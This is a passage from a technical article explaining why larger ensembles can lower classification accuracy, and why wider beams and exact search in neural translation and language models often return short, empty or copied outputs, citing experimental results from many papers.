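Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. A member that gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 has a cross-entropy of 1.61, compared with 0.22 for one that gives it 0.8. With more members, the average probability approaches 0.44 and is rarely very low, so cross-entropy improves. But because 0.44 is below 0.5, the ensemble ends up choosing the wrong answer, whereas a single member has a 40% chance of being right.

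For forests that vote, Probst and Boulesteix derive an exact formula for the Brier score, taking the share of trees that vote for an answer as its probability. If one tree is wrong on a case with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected score with $T$ trees is

$$\varepsilon^2 + \frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{T}$$

The expected Brier score falls as $T$ grows, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.55$, it improves from 0.55 with one tree to about 0.30 in the limit, while the chance that the forest is wrong rises from 55% to 100%.

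Adding members can also worsen measures of ranking such as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Probst and Boulesteix consider a positive case that receives 40% of the trees' votes on average and a negative case that receives 60%. A small forest sometimes ranks them correctly by chance, and a larger one does so less often.

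Mattei reports a similar difference in practice for two popular kinds of neural ensemble. In deep ensembles the members are separately trained networks, and in Monte Carlo dropout they are runs of one network with different units switched off at random. Both do extremely well on measures such as cross-entropy, but he calls their accuracy "a bit less impressive".

### What the theorem for classification error guarantees

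Mattei and Garreau prove that, for classification error, the effect of adding members to a large ensemble depends on its limiting prediction, the average it approaches as the number of members grows without bound. The members must be independent and have the same distribution. Once the ensemble is large enough, each additional member lowers the expected error if the limiting prediction gives the right answer the highest score, and raises it if the right answer gets the lowest score.

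"Eventually" means beyond some number of members, which the theorem doesn't specify. The result also needs technical conditions that Mattei and Garreau describe as "not-so-mild". With two possible answers, the members' scores must vary continuously or, if the members cast votes, each must have some chance of abstaining. Abstentions make ties possible in odd groups as well as even ones, which removes the zigzag in Condorcet's setting.

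With three or more possible answers, the right one can be neither the most nor the least likely, and then neither half of the theorem applies. For the fact-checking claim in the first section, the right verdict came second of four, with 34% of the runs. By the law of large numbers, the accuracy of the vote still approaches zero as the number of runs grows, but this theorem doesn't guarantee that every increase lowers it.

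Mattei and Garreau prove a similar result for smooth losses that are convex in some places and concave in others. When $K$ is large, the expected loss is approximately

$$L(\bar{y}_\infty) + \frac{L''(\bar{y}_\infty)\,\sigma^2}{2K}$$

where $\bar{y}_\infty$ is the limiting prediction, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one member and $L''$ is the second derivative of the loss. If the loss curves upwards at the limiting prediction, the second term is positive and more members shrink it, so the loss falls. If the loss curves downwards there, the term is negative. It represents the benefit of landing closer to the truth by chance, and more members shrink that benefit, so the loss rises.

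### Skin lesions and film ratings

Mattei and Garreau tested the classification result on DermaMNIST, a set of small images of skin lesions. They kept two classes that are hard to tell apart, melanoma and a benign growth called keratosis, and trained a small network on 1,548 images. Each ensemble averaged the network's outputs over runs with Monte Carlo dropout. They tested the ensembles on 443 images and repeated the procedure 500 times for each ensemble size.

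Cross-entropy fell steadily as the ensemble grew, including on the images that the limiting prediction got wrong. Accuracy over the whole test set showed no clear trend. Mattei and Garreau found that accuracy rose on the images the limiting prediction got right and fell on those it got wrong, and these gains and losses roughly offset each other. The experiment used one small network on one task, so it illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how often the losses outweigh the gains. A user also can't separate the two groups of images in advance, because that requires knowing the right answers.

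The second experiment used guesses from about 450 people, who had predicted the audience score, out of 100, that each of 20 films would receive on Rotten Tomatoes several months later. For crowds of one to 50, Mattei and Garreau drew guesses at random, averaged them and compared the result with the actual score, repeating this 10,000 times. They present the results for six films.

Squared error, which is convex, fell with crowd size for all six films, including those the crowd as a whole misjudged badly. It fell because a lone guesser has the crowd's shared error plus an individual error, and averaging reduces only the individual error.

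They also used two non-convex losses that level off for large errors, so an error of 40 points is penalized only slightly more than an error of 30. They set both losses to switch from convex to concave at an error of 10 points. As the crowd grew, these losses fell for *Ghost in the Shell* and *The Space Between Us* but rose for *John Wick 2*, *Beauty and the Beast* and *Logan*. The average guess for the sixth film, *Smurfs: The Lost Village*, was off by about 13.8 points, fairly close to the switching point. Its losses fell at first and rose later, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem applies only to large enough crowds. Testing only small crowds on that film would have wrongly suggested that the losses keep falling as the crowd grows.

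*When are ensembles really effective?* proves that ensembling improves classification significantly when the rate at which members disagree is large relative to their average error rate. A low ratio of disagreement to error is therefore a warning sign, and it is easier to measure than the limiting prediction. The two-answer vote shows why the ratio is informative. If every question has the same $p$, two members disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$ and each is wrong with probability $1-p$, so the ratio is $2p$, which is above 1 exactly when $p$ is above 1/2. In the mixed test, the ratio is 1.7 for the easy questions and 0.9 for the hard ones. For the whole test it is only 1.07, even though a single member is right 65% of the time.

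## Experiments that vary beam width in translation and related tasks

In text, unlike in the puzzles, a higher-scoring output can be worse. To see how often this matters, researchers take a trained translation system, change only the beam width and measure the quality of the translations. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) reports this experiment for eight language pairs, using systems the University of Edinburgh had built for a competition the year before.

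When translations were ranked by the plain model score, the best beam width ranged from 4, for pairs such as Czech to English, to about 30 for English to Romanian. Wider beams made the translations worse in almost every case. With length normalisation, the best widths were between 30 and 50 in almost all cases, and the best BLEU score was higher for five of the eight language pairs, but quality still fell at larger widths. Koehn and Knowles attributed the decline mainly to shorter translations.

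A year later, *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* gave the effect its usual name. Yang, Huang and Ma trained a Chinese-to-English system on two million sentence pairs, and its BLEU score began to fall once the beam width passed 3. Older phrase-based statistical systems, which assemble a translation from a table of matching phrases, used beam widths of 100 to 500 and benefited from them.

Short outputs have a scoring advantage in both phrase-based and neural systems, but phrase-based systems offset it with a fixed reward per word. Phrase-based systems also finish only when they have covered the whole source sentence, whereas a neural system can write the end marker and finish at any step. A wide beam therefore gives a neural system many more chances to stop partway through the translation.

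### Why wider beams end translations early

Yang and colleagues explain the shortening in two steps. A wider beam keeps more partial translations, including some that have just received an unlikely end marker, so finished outputs appear earlier. The search then picks the highest-scoring finished output, which tends to be one of the shortest. The researchers found that the first, second and third finished outputs all appeared earlier as the beam widened.

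Long sentences are especially vulnerable to being cut short. Suppose a translation still needs 50 tokens and each has a probability of 0.8. The continuation has a probability of $0.8^{50}$, or about 1 in 70,000, so stopping immediately gets a higher model score if the end marker has a higher probability than that. With ten tokens left, the end marker would need a probability above about 11%.

Kulikov, Eremeev and Cho (2021), in *Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, turned this comparison into a measure. They take a human reference translation and check, at each position $t$ before the end, whether

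$$P(\text{end} \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x) > \prod_{t'=t}^{T} P(y_{t'} \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t'-1}, x)$$

The oversmoothing rate is the share of possible cut-off points at which the model gives the truncated translation a higher score than the complete one. It ranged from 34% to 56% across the systems tested.

Provilkov and Malinin (*Multi-Sentence Resampling*, 2021) measured how much early endings damage translations. They translated French talks into English at beam widths of 5 and 400, without length normalisation, and sorted the sentences by what changed between the two widths.

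| Change from width 5 to width 400 | Share of sentences | BLEU at width 5 | BLEU at width 400 | Approximate effect on overall BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same quality or better | 90% | 38.8 | 39.3 | +0.41 |
| Same translation, cut off early | 3% | 38.7 | 0.1 | −1.16 |
| Worse in some other way | 7% | 36.7 | 30.8 | −0.42 |

The truncated translations were 3% of the total but did nearly three times as much damage as all the other worsened translations combined. They averaged 54 tokens at width 5, more than twice the test-set average, and shrank to about nine tokens.

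BLEU penalizes short translations by multiplying the score by $e^{1-1/r}$ when their length is a fraction $r < 1$ of the reference length. The Chinese-to-English system's translations had a length ratio of 0.87 at a width of 5, so the penalty lowered its score by about 14%. The lower score still reflects a real loss of quality, because a translation that is much too short must have left something out. Yang and colleagues also cite a parallel study by Murray and Chiang that found the same pattern with METEOR, a different measure.

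### Copies of the source sentence

Short outputs don't explain every drop in accuracy. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, ranked outputs by length-normalised scores, yet BLEU on 500 English sentences translated into French still fell from 41.6 at a beam width of 5 to 33.5 at a width of 200.

They saw a similar decline without using a beam. They drew up to 10,000 random translations of each sentence and kept the most probable one. As the number of draws grew, the chosen translations became more probable, but their BLEU score eventually fell. Length explains little of this drop, since the brevity penalty only moved from 0.975 after 300 draws to 0.966 after 10,000. Pruning can't have caused it either, because random sampling doesn't prune.

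Ott and colleagues found the cause of the drop in accuracy by plotting each sampled translation's probability against its BLEU score. For one sentence, a cluster of outputs had a very high probability but almost no overlap with the French reference. These outputs were near-copies of the English source sentence.

The model had learned to copy the source from its training data. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of the translations in the two main training sets were largely copies of the source, sharing at least half of their words with it. In the English-to-French output, copying rose with beam width, from 2.6% at a width of 1 to 2.9% at 5, 3.2% at 10 and 3.5% at 20.

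Ott and colleagues also manipulated the training data to test whether copies cause the fall, since an increase of 0.9 percentage points doesn't prove that they do. They started with 270,000 English–German sentence pairs from news commentary, which contained no copies, and replaced a random share of the German sentences with their English sources. When 1% of the pairs were copies, BLEU at a beam width of 20 was 3.3 points lower than with none. When 10% were copies, BLEU fell by more than half at every width tested except 1. A model trained on the clean pairs improved as the beam widened.

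Wide beams are more affected because only the start of a copy is unlikely. The first copied word has a very low probability because the model favours words in the target language. After about three copied tokens, the model gives each further one a probability close to 1. Suppose the first token of a copy has a probability of 0.02 and the other 19 have 0.99 each. The whole copy then has a probability of 0.0165, compared with 0.0115 for a good translation of the same length whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8. A narrow beam will probably drop the copy at the first step, but by the $1/p$ rule, a width of 60 is certain to keep it. Length normalisation doesn't change the ranking, since the two outputs are equally long.

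Ott and colleagues tried two remedies on a larger English–German training set. One was to filter the data from 5.9 million pairs to 4 million. The other was to discard any finished output that shared at least half of its words with the source. Each remedy greatly reduced the fall, and together they raised BLEU by 0.5 over the original system.

A more accurate model would not necessarily avoid the problem. Suppose 2% of the translations in the training data are copies, and a sentence has 1,000 equally good translations that share the remaining 98%. A model that matched the data perfectly would give each good translation a probability of 0.098% and the copy a probability of 2%, about twenty times as high. The copy would be its most probable output, even though a random sample would be a good translation 98% of the time. Ott and colleagues raise this possibility and caution that copying doesn't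 necessarily indicate a failure of the search or the model.

Yang and colleagues object that copying occurs only in data for European languages. Their Chinese-to-English system also showed the beam search curse, so copying can't be the whole explanation. But related errors still occur in multilingual systems. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) reports that wider beams produced more output in the wrong language for German to French and Czech to German, while BLEU dropped significantly. When the French-to-German output was mistakenly in French, it was nearly a copy of the source, with an average BLEU score of 85.3 measured against the source.

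### An unlikely token followed by likely ones

Early endings and copies both begin with an improbable token. In *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, Cohen and Beck (2019) found this pattern in translation, summarisation and image captioning. As the beam widened, more of the selected outputs contained a very unlikely token near the start, followed by tokens that were highly likely given what came before. These outputs tended to be worse than outputs without the pattern, even when the outputs without it had a lower overall probability.

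To measure how unlikely a choice is, Cohen and Beck compare it with the most likely token at the same step:

$$\text{gap}_t = \max_{v} \log P(v \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x) - \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Greedy decoding always has a gap of zero. In the copying example, if the best first token has a probability of 0.8 and the copied one 0.02, the gap is $\log 40$, or about 3.7. If the best token has a probability of 0.8 and the end marker 1 in 70,000, the end marker's gap is about 10.9.

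Their remedy is to stop beam search from making choices with a large gap. A limit of 3 would exclude both the copy and the early ending above, at any beam width. With such a limit, wider beams no longer lowered quality.

This is good evidence that such outputs cause the fall, and the explanation covers more than length or copying alone. But the constraint leaves the model's ranking unchanged and keeps the search away from some outputs that the model scores highly, so it introduces search errors to avoid model errors. It would also exclude a good translation that started with an unusual word.

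*Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019) cites earlier work on captioning in which larger beams worsened the top-ranked output and also made the captions less diverse.

### What the remedies recover

Most remedies for short outputs change the score used to rank candidate outputs. Yang and colleagues compared several on the same Chinese-to-English system. With the plain model score and a beam width of 5, the system reached 32.88 BLEU on their test set, and its translations were 0.87 times as long as the references. The table shows the results for wider beams, each averaged over three neighbouring widths.

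| Method | BLEU, widths 14–16 | BLEU, widths 39–41 | Length ratio, widths 39–41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | 34.07 | 34.26 | 0.88 |
| Length normalisation, optimal stopping | 35.00 | 35.14 | 0.91 |
| Bounded word reward | 35.76 | 35.98 | 0.98 |
| Bounded word reward, predicted length | 35.81 | 36.13 | 0.97 |
| BP-Norm | 35.84 | 36.22 | 0.99 |

Optimal stopping continues a length-normalised search until no unfinished output can overtake the best finished one. The rule works because an output's total log-probability can only fall as tokens are added. If the best unfinished output has a total of −6 and the maximum length is 40 tokens, its final score per token can't exceed −6/40, or −0.15. Once a finished output scores at least −0.15, the search can stop.

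Bounded word reward adds a fixed amount to the log-probability for each word, up to an expected length. In this experiment the amount was 1.3, which is equivalent to multiplying an output's probability by about 3.7 for each word. The simpler version estimates the expected length by multiplying the source length by a fixed ratio, while the other uses a small network to predict the ratio for each sentence. BP-Norm adds the logarithm of BLEU's brevity penalty, calculated from the predicted length, to the length-normalised score. Because BP-Norm is modelled on BLEU's structure, BLEU scores may exaggerate its advantage.

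Every method in the table did slightly better at widths around 40 than around 15, so the curse had disappeared over this range. The stopping rule raised BLEU by about 0.9 points by removing only search errors, without changing the scorer. Better search can therefore still improve translations when the score is less biased towards short ones.

Provilkov and Malinin changed the training data instead. Training data for translation contains few long sentences. In the French–English data, only 30% of sentences had more than 30 tokens, roughly the length at which wide beams began to do worse. They built new training examples by joining between one and four randomly chosen sentences, with their translations, which made the average example 2.5 times as long.

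| Translation direction | Plain score, before | Plain score, after | Length-normalised, before | Length-normalised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 38.37 | 39.23 | 38.74 | 39.40 |
| English to French | 40.53 | 40.95 | 40.06 | 40.64 |
| Vietnamese to English | 29.56 | 30.08 | 29.57 | 30.01 |
| English to Vietnamese | 30.99 | 31.17 | 31.78 | 32.54 |
| English to German | 27.01 | 27.29 | 26.61 | 26.92 |
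| German to English | 30.15 | 30.59 | 30.96 | 31.25 |

These BLEU scores come from the software's default beam search, and the benefit was larger with wide beams. For French to English, the retrained system at a width of 800 beat the original at any width, though its quality still declined slowly as the beam widened. Repeating the existing long sentences more often helped only a little, so the variety of long examples matters as well as their number. On average, training took about 80% more steps.

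Provilkov and Malinin also found that length normalisation alone prevented the fall for French to English, up to a width of 800. This seems to conflict with the falls that Koehn and Knowles, and Ott and colleagues, found despite normalisation. Differences in the training data are a plausible reason, since normalisation can't demote a copy of the source sentence that is as long as a proper translation.

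Kulikov and colleagues trained their models directly against early endings. After normal training, they continued with a loss that combined the usual one with a penalty:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{usual}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{early}}$$

The penalty is positive at each position of the reference translation where ending would score higher than continuing, or only very slightly lower. As the weight $\alpha$ increased to 0.95, the oversmoothing rate fell from 34% to 3% for one German-to-English system and from 56% to 17% for a Chinese-to-English one. The models remained about as good at predicting the reference translations.

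With a weight of 0.8 or more, the length of the translations hardly changed as the beam widened. Their quality still fell, though much less than before, and it did not improve at the small widths people normally use. The remaining fall suggests that early endings were not the only cause. Kulikov and colleagues conclude that the success of beam search with small widths "continues to remain a mystery".

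### Speech recognition

Speech recognition systems can use the same kind of network and the same search to turn a recording into text. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

*Listen, Attend and Spell* (Chan, Jaitly and colleagues, 2015) describes an early system of this kind that did not show the beam search curse. The network was trained on about three million voice searches. Its word error rate improved up to a beam width of 16 and then levelled off, and was 14.1% at a width of 32. The paper reports only a small bias towards short outputs.

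The beam often contained a better transcript than the one the system returned. If someone who knew the right answer had picked the best of the 32 candidates, the error rate would have been 4.3%. Using a separate language model to help rank the candidates lowered the system's actual error rate to 10.3%. For this system, improving the scorer was far more useful than widening the beam beyond 16.

Provilkov and Malinin found that accuracy did fall when they tested much larger widths on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Without length normalisation, increasing the width from 5 to 400 raised the word error rate by about 0.6 percentage points. Nearly all of this increase came from the 0.9% of transcripts that the wide beam cut short, where the error rate rose from 22.9% to 86.5%. Length normalisation again prevented the fall in accuracy.

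The two results are compatible, since the voice search experiment used far narrower beams. The audiobook training data also contained many more long sentences than the translation data, and quality began to fall only beyond about 60 tokens, compared with 30 for translation. This supports the view that a model mispredicts where an output should end mainly at lengths that are rare in its training data.

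The problem may not occur at all in other tasks with short outputs. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (2021) tested networks that generate inflected forms of words letter by letter. It found that an empty output was the most probable one only in extreme cases, such as when models were trained on fewer than 100 examples.

### Language-model translators

Most of these experiments used networks built solely for translation, but the best systems are now general language models adapted to the task. *Salute the Classic* (2024) revisited the challenges Koehn and Knowles listed by training Llama 2, an open language model, to translate German into English. The paper suggests that the beam search problem may not apply to language models.

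However, its comparison of search methods uses a narrow beam of width 5, which gave a BLEU score of 41.6, compared with 39.2 for random sampling that strongly favoured likely tokens. On COMET, a learned measure that focuses more on meaning, the scores were closer, at 83.9 and 83.5. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) also found that a width of 5 consistently gave better translations than sampling, though more slowly. Neither comparison shows what would happen at a width of 100.

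Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested beam widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7 on two large systems: NLLB-200, a network built for translation, and Tower+, a language model with nine billion parameters. They avoided wider beams because of the earlier findings. When NLLB-200 translated from English into 124 languages, roughly half of them benefited from a width of 7.

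They also tried to predict, for 364 language pairs, how much NLLB-200 would gain from widening the beam from 1 to 7. The language features and an estimate of the available training data explained 53% of the variation in how much the output's probability rose, but only 9% of the variation in how much its quality improved. This suggests that, even with narrow beams, a large increase in model score doesn't reliably bring a large improvement in translation quality.

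No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to widen the beam of a language-model translator to 50 or more, so it is unknown whether quality still falls at those widths. Speed is one obstacle. In *Salute the Classic*, the Llama 2 system averaged about 30 seconds per translation, compared with 0.3 seconds for a conventional network.

### Which sentences get worse

The average score can fall even when many individual outputs improve. *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Curse and Search Errors with Model Errors* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared beam widths of 5 and 100 on each of 3,004 test sentences.

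| Direction | BLEU at width 5 | BLEU at width 100 | Sentences better at 100 | Unchanged | Sentences worse at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 28.9 | 27.4 | 506 | 1,968 | 530 |
| German to English | 33.8 | 33.2 | 515 | 1,976 | 513 |

About two-thirds of the sentences had the same BLEU score at both widths, and the rest split almost evenly between better and worse. In German-to-English translation, slightly more sentences improved than got worse, but overall BLEU fell by 0.6 points because some of the losses were large.

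He and colleagues also compared the model scores. When these differed, the wider beam usually found an output with a higher score, as intended. If the increase was small, the translation was about as likely to improve as to get worse, but large increases tended to go with worse translations. A sudden jump in model score as the beam widens may therefore indicate a worse translation, and He and colleagues suggest identifying sentences where this happens and using a narrow beam for them.

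Further training didn't remove the problem. He and colleagues tested versions of the English-to-German model saved at intervals during training and found no strong link between a version's accuracy and how much that accuracy fell with wider beams. More accurate versions had better translations among their top 100 candidates, but didn't necessarily give those translations the highest scores.

Changing the beam width can't separate the effect of fewer search errors from the effect of the model scoring some worse translations above better ones, because the change in BLEU combines both. Even if the model score rises, the output at a width of 100 may still not be the mode. These experiments therefore can't show how many of the good translations from a narrow beam were search errors, or how good the translations would be without search errors.

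## Experiments with exact search: when the highest-scoring output is wrong

An exact search always returns the mode, which is the output the model scores highest. It makes no search errors, so any fault in its output comes from the model's ranking. Stahlberg and Byrne built an exact search for English-to-German translation and ran it on 2,169 sentences. For more than half of them, the mode was an empty translation.

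### Depth-first search with a safe cut-off

Beam search extends several partial outputs side by side. A depth-first search follows one partial output to its end before it goes back to try another. Stahlberg and Byrne's version works as follows:

1. Run an ordinary beam search and record its output and model score. This is the score to beat.
2. Start from an empty output and try each possible next token in turn, beginning with the end marker.
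3. If the score with the new token is below the score to beat, abandon that partial output and everything that starts with it.
4. If the new token is the end marker and the score is higher than the score to beat, record this output and its score instead.
5. If the new token is any other token, extend the partial output in the same way.
6. When there is nothing left to try, return the recorded output.

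The cut-off in step 3 is safe because every additional token lowers the score. A partial output that already scores below a finished one can't lead to the mode.

In the earlier invented model with first tokens A, B and C, beam search at width 2 returned "B u", with a probability of 0.11. Starting from that score, the depth-first search soon finds "A u", with 0.1615. It can then abandon C, whose probability is 0.1, without computing any continuations. It still has to extend "B u" and "B v", at 0.22 and 0.18, before it can rule them out.

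Exact search takes much longer for some sentences than for others. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) reports that exact search needed at most 1,000 runs of the network for about half of the sentences in the translation tests, but around 100,000 or more for some. Beam search with a width of 10 needs about 300 runs for a translation of 30 tokens.

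### Empty translations

| Search | BLEU | Length compared with reference | Search errors | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0.0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0.0% | 51.8% |

A width of 100 still left search errors on 53.6% of sentences, only four points fewer than a width of 10.

Beam search at width 10 returned no empty translations, so it made a search error on every sentence whose mode was empty. These sentences account for 51.8 percentage points of the 57.7% search error rate. Beam search missed a mode that contained words on only about 6% of sentences. Most of its search errors therefore prevented an empty translation.

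Empty modes were most common for long source sentences, and almost every one of more than 40 tokens had an empty mode. The problem occurred in other network designs too. A recurrent network had empty modes for 47.7% of sentences and a convolutional one for 41.2%. A larger version of the main network had the best BLEU score with beam search but still had empty modes for 25.8% of sentences.

### Exact search at a fixed length

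Even when Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty outputs by requiring translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the highest-scoring translations were only 0.3 to 0.5 times its length. The model scored short outputs too highly in general, and the empty output was the extreme case.

They then ran the search with a fixed output length and, separately, with length normalisation. Since a normalised score can rise as the output grows, they needed a separate cut-off for each length. For example, if the beam search output averages −0.5 per token, a 20-token output needs a total score above −10 to beat it, so the search for 20-token outputs can abandon any partial output whose total has already fallen below −10.

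These searches take longer, and the results below cover only the 48.3% of sentences whose search finished within a day. These sentences are probably easier than average, since beam search scored 37.0 on them and 30.3 on the full set.

| Search | Score | BLEU | Length compared with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 10 | Plain | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact | Plain | 27.2 | 0.74 |
| Exact, same length as the width-10 output | Plain | 37.0 | 1.00 |
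| Exact, same length as the reference | Plain | 37.9 | 1.01 |
| Beam search, width 10 | Length-normalised | 36.3 | 1.03 |
| Exact | Length-normalised | 36.4 | 1.03 |

When the length was suitable, the model's highest-scoring translation was as good as the one from beam search or slightly better. Exact search with length normalisation still fell 0.6 points short of 37.0, and Stahlberg and Byrne conclude from this that normalisation doesn't fix the underlying model. But beam search with the same normalised score fell just as short, so the loss came from the change of score and not from the more thorough search.

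### Empty modes in language models

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, extended exact search to language models with seven billion parameters, over 20 times the size of the translation and story models they also tested. (MAP, short for maximum a posteriori, is a common name for choosing the mode.) They gave 1,000 instructions to LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose model, and to Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA-7B trained further on instructions and answers.

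| Model | Inputs with an empty mode |
|---|---|
| Chinese-to-English translation model | 57.7% |
| Story-completion model | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | 16% |
| Guanaco | 7.7% |

Alpaca and Guanaco were trained on data in which every instruction had a full answer, which probably explains their lower rates. But Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 of the 1,000 instructions, and Guanaco's mode was often a fragment of the instruction. LLaMA-7B's mode often repeated the instruction.

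The type of instruction affected whether the mode was empty. LLaMA-7B had non-empty modes mostly for instructions with a single factual answer. The instructions for which Alpaca and Guanaco had empty modes were generally much more open-ended.

Yoshida and colleagues also found the most probable output of each length up to 12 tokens. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the translation model's most probable output of any length was empty, with a log-probability of −7.91. Its best four-token output was "Four people died", at −9.22. Its best 12-token output was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at −9.60. That is a good translation, and the empty output was only about five times as probable. Across the inputs they studied, nearly all of the most probable outputs of a given length were fluent and relevant when the length allowed a full sentence.

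### Training that favours short outputs

Researchers disagree about why the highest-scoring output is so often bad. Some attribute this to training. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) trained a German-to-English system on data with no empty translations, yet with a beam width of 512 it returned an empty translation for 52.5% of 200 test sentences.

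Shi and colleagues identified two causes of empty outputs. The first is label smoothing, a common technique that trains the model to give the correct token a probability of, say, 0.9 instead of 1 and to spread the rest over the vocabulary. This slightly lowers the probability of every token in a normal translation, and these reductions add up. For a 20-token translation, they estimate a log-probability of −8.0 without smoothing, above the empty output's −8.94. With smoothing, the translation drops to −10.2, below the empty output's −9.41. Turning smoothing off reduced the share of empty outputs, but only to 43.0%.

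The second cause is that every sentence ends with the same marker, whatever its length. The network learns that this marker is very common and assigns it some probability even at positions where it never occurred in training, including the first. When Shi and colleagues gave each sentence length its own end marker, the share of empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%, even with label smoothing on.

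Another test, on English-to-German translation without label smoothing, supports this account. Removing training pairs in which the translation had an unusual length for its source, so that only the most common half of the lengths remained, reduced empty outputs from 42.5% to 1.0%.

These are controlled changes to training, so they are good evidence about what caused the empty outputs in these systems. They don't explain every bad mode, because with separate end markers the German-to-English translations were still only 0.74 times as long as the references.

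### Rare noise in the training data

Even a perfectly trained model can rank a copied source sentence above every good translation, as in the previous section's example. Yoshida and colleagues extend this argument to any rare, repetitive noise. Suppose an input has $G$ equally likely good outputs, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples are noise, drawn equally from $B$ bad outputs. A perfectly trained model gives each good output a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/G$ and each bad one $\varepsilon/B$. The mode is good only if

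$$\varepsilon < \frac{B}{G+B}$$

If a short sentence has 20 good outputs and 10 bad ones, the noise must stay below one third for the mode to be good, which is easy to achieve. But a scientific paper might have $2^{100}$ possible good abstracts, and with 10 bad ones the noise must then stay below $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$. If one training example in a trillion were noise, the mode would be a bad output, although a random sample from the model would be bad only once in a trillion draws.

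Contamination can't be the direct source of the empty outputs that Shi and colleagues studied, because their data had no empty translations. The model itself gave the empty output too much probability. But the same arithmetic applies wherever the probability comes from. As a sentence gets longer, the number of good translations grows roughly exponentially, and the probability of each one shrinks. For the Chinese-to-English model, Yoshida and colleagues found that the probability of an empty output also fell with source length, but far more slowly than the probability of each good translation.

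### Many good outputs, each with a small probability

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, object to judging a model by its mode, the single most probable output. They think searching for that output is the mistake and that the model itself may be sound.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a biased coin to explain why the mode can be unrepresentative. If heads has a probability of 0.9, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence occurs about once in 38,000 attempts, but a typical sequence has around ten tails.

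Eikema and Aziz tested how thinly translation models spread their probability by drawing 1,000 random translations of each test sentence. Between English and German, the different translations covered an average of only 7% to 9% of the total probability. Between English and either Nepali or Sinhala, for which there is little training data, they covered less than 1%. The beam search output appeared among the 1,000 samples for fewer than half of the sentences translated between English and German, and for fewer than one in ten of those translated between English and Nepali or Sinhala.

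The empty output was also rare. In 1,000 samples per sentence of the test data, it appeared at least once for between 3% and 33% of sentences, depending on the language pair, and for those sentences it appeared 1.2 times on average. The random samples also resembled human translations in length and word choice more closely than the beam search outputs did, which suggests that the models had learned much about translation that their modes don't reflect.

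This is a good reason not to call a model bad because its mode is bad, but low probability doesn't by itself make an output bad. Yoshida and colleagues give a counterexample in which the training texts are good 100-word stories, except that each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. A random sample from a perfect model then contains ten mistakes on average, while the mode contains none, even though it is at least as rare as the run of 100 heads. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) gives a similar reply to Eikema and Aziz. It agrees that a model should be judged by its whole distribution, but looks for the specific causes of bad modes and for ways to use high-probability outputs despite them.

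Stahlberg and colleagues used the same network design to compare translation with grammar correction, which has far fewer acceptable answers. In translation, even a beam width of 500 missed the model's highest-scoring output for more than 20% of sentences in every language pair, and quality fell sharply at large widths. In grammar correction, beam search always found the highest-scoring output at widths above 10, and quality levelled off instead of falling. The model gave its top correction a probability of about 40% on average.

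So neither the network design nor next-token training is enough to produce a bad mode. The number of acceptable answers makes a large difference, which fits both the contamination argument and Eikema and Aziz's view. Within translation, sentences with more varied human translations also had more search errors, though the correlation was weak (0.24).

In a later position paper, *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, Eikema (2024) argues that no existing explanation is complete. A model must give sensible probabilities for inputs it has never seen, and Eikema thinks this makes it spread probability widely. On this view, good modes are possible, and Eikema accepts that models for more constrained tasks learn them, but we should not expect them in open-ended text.

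### What narrow beams avoid

In *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) ask why beam search's outputs are so good if the most probable output is bad and beam search rarely finds it. They propose that a narrow beam favours text that spreads its information evenly. A token's information, or surprisal, is its negative log-probability. According to a theory in cognitive science, people prefer sentences without sudden peaks in surprisal.

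They express this preference as a penalty on the model score:

$$\log P(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_{t} \bigl(u_t - u_t^{\min}\bigr)^2$$

Here $u_t$ is the surprisal of the chosen token, $u_t^{\min}$ is the surprisal of the most probable token at the same step, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The difference $u_t - u_t^{\min}$ is the gap that Cohen and Beck measured. When $\lambda = 0$, the best output is the mode. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the best output becomes the one that greedy decoding finds. Meister and colleagues prove a similar result for beam search.

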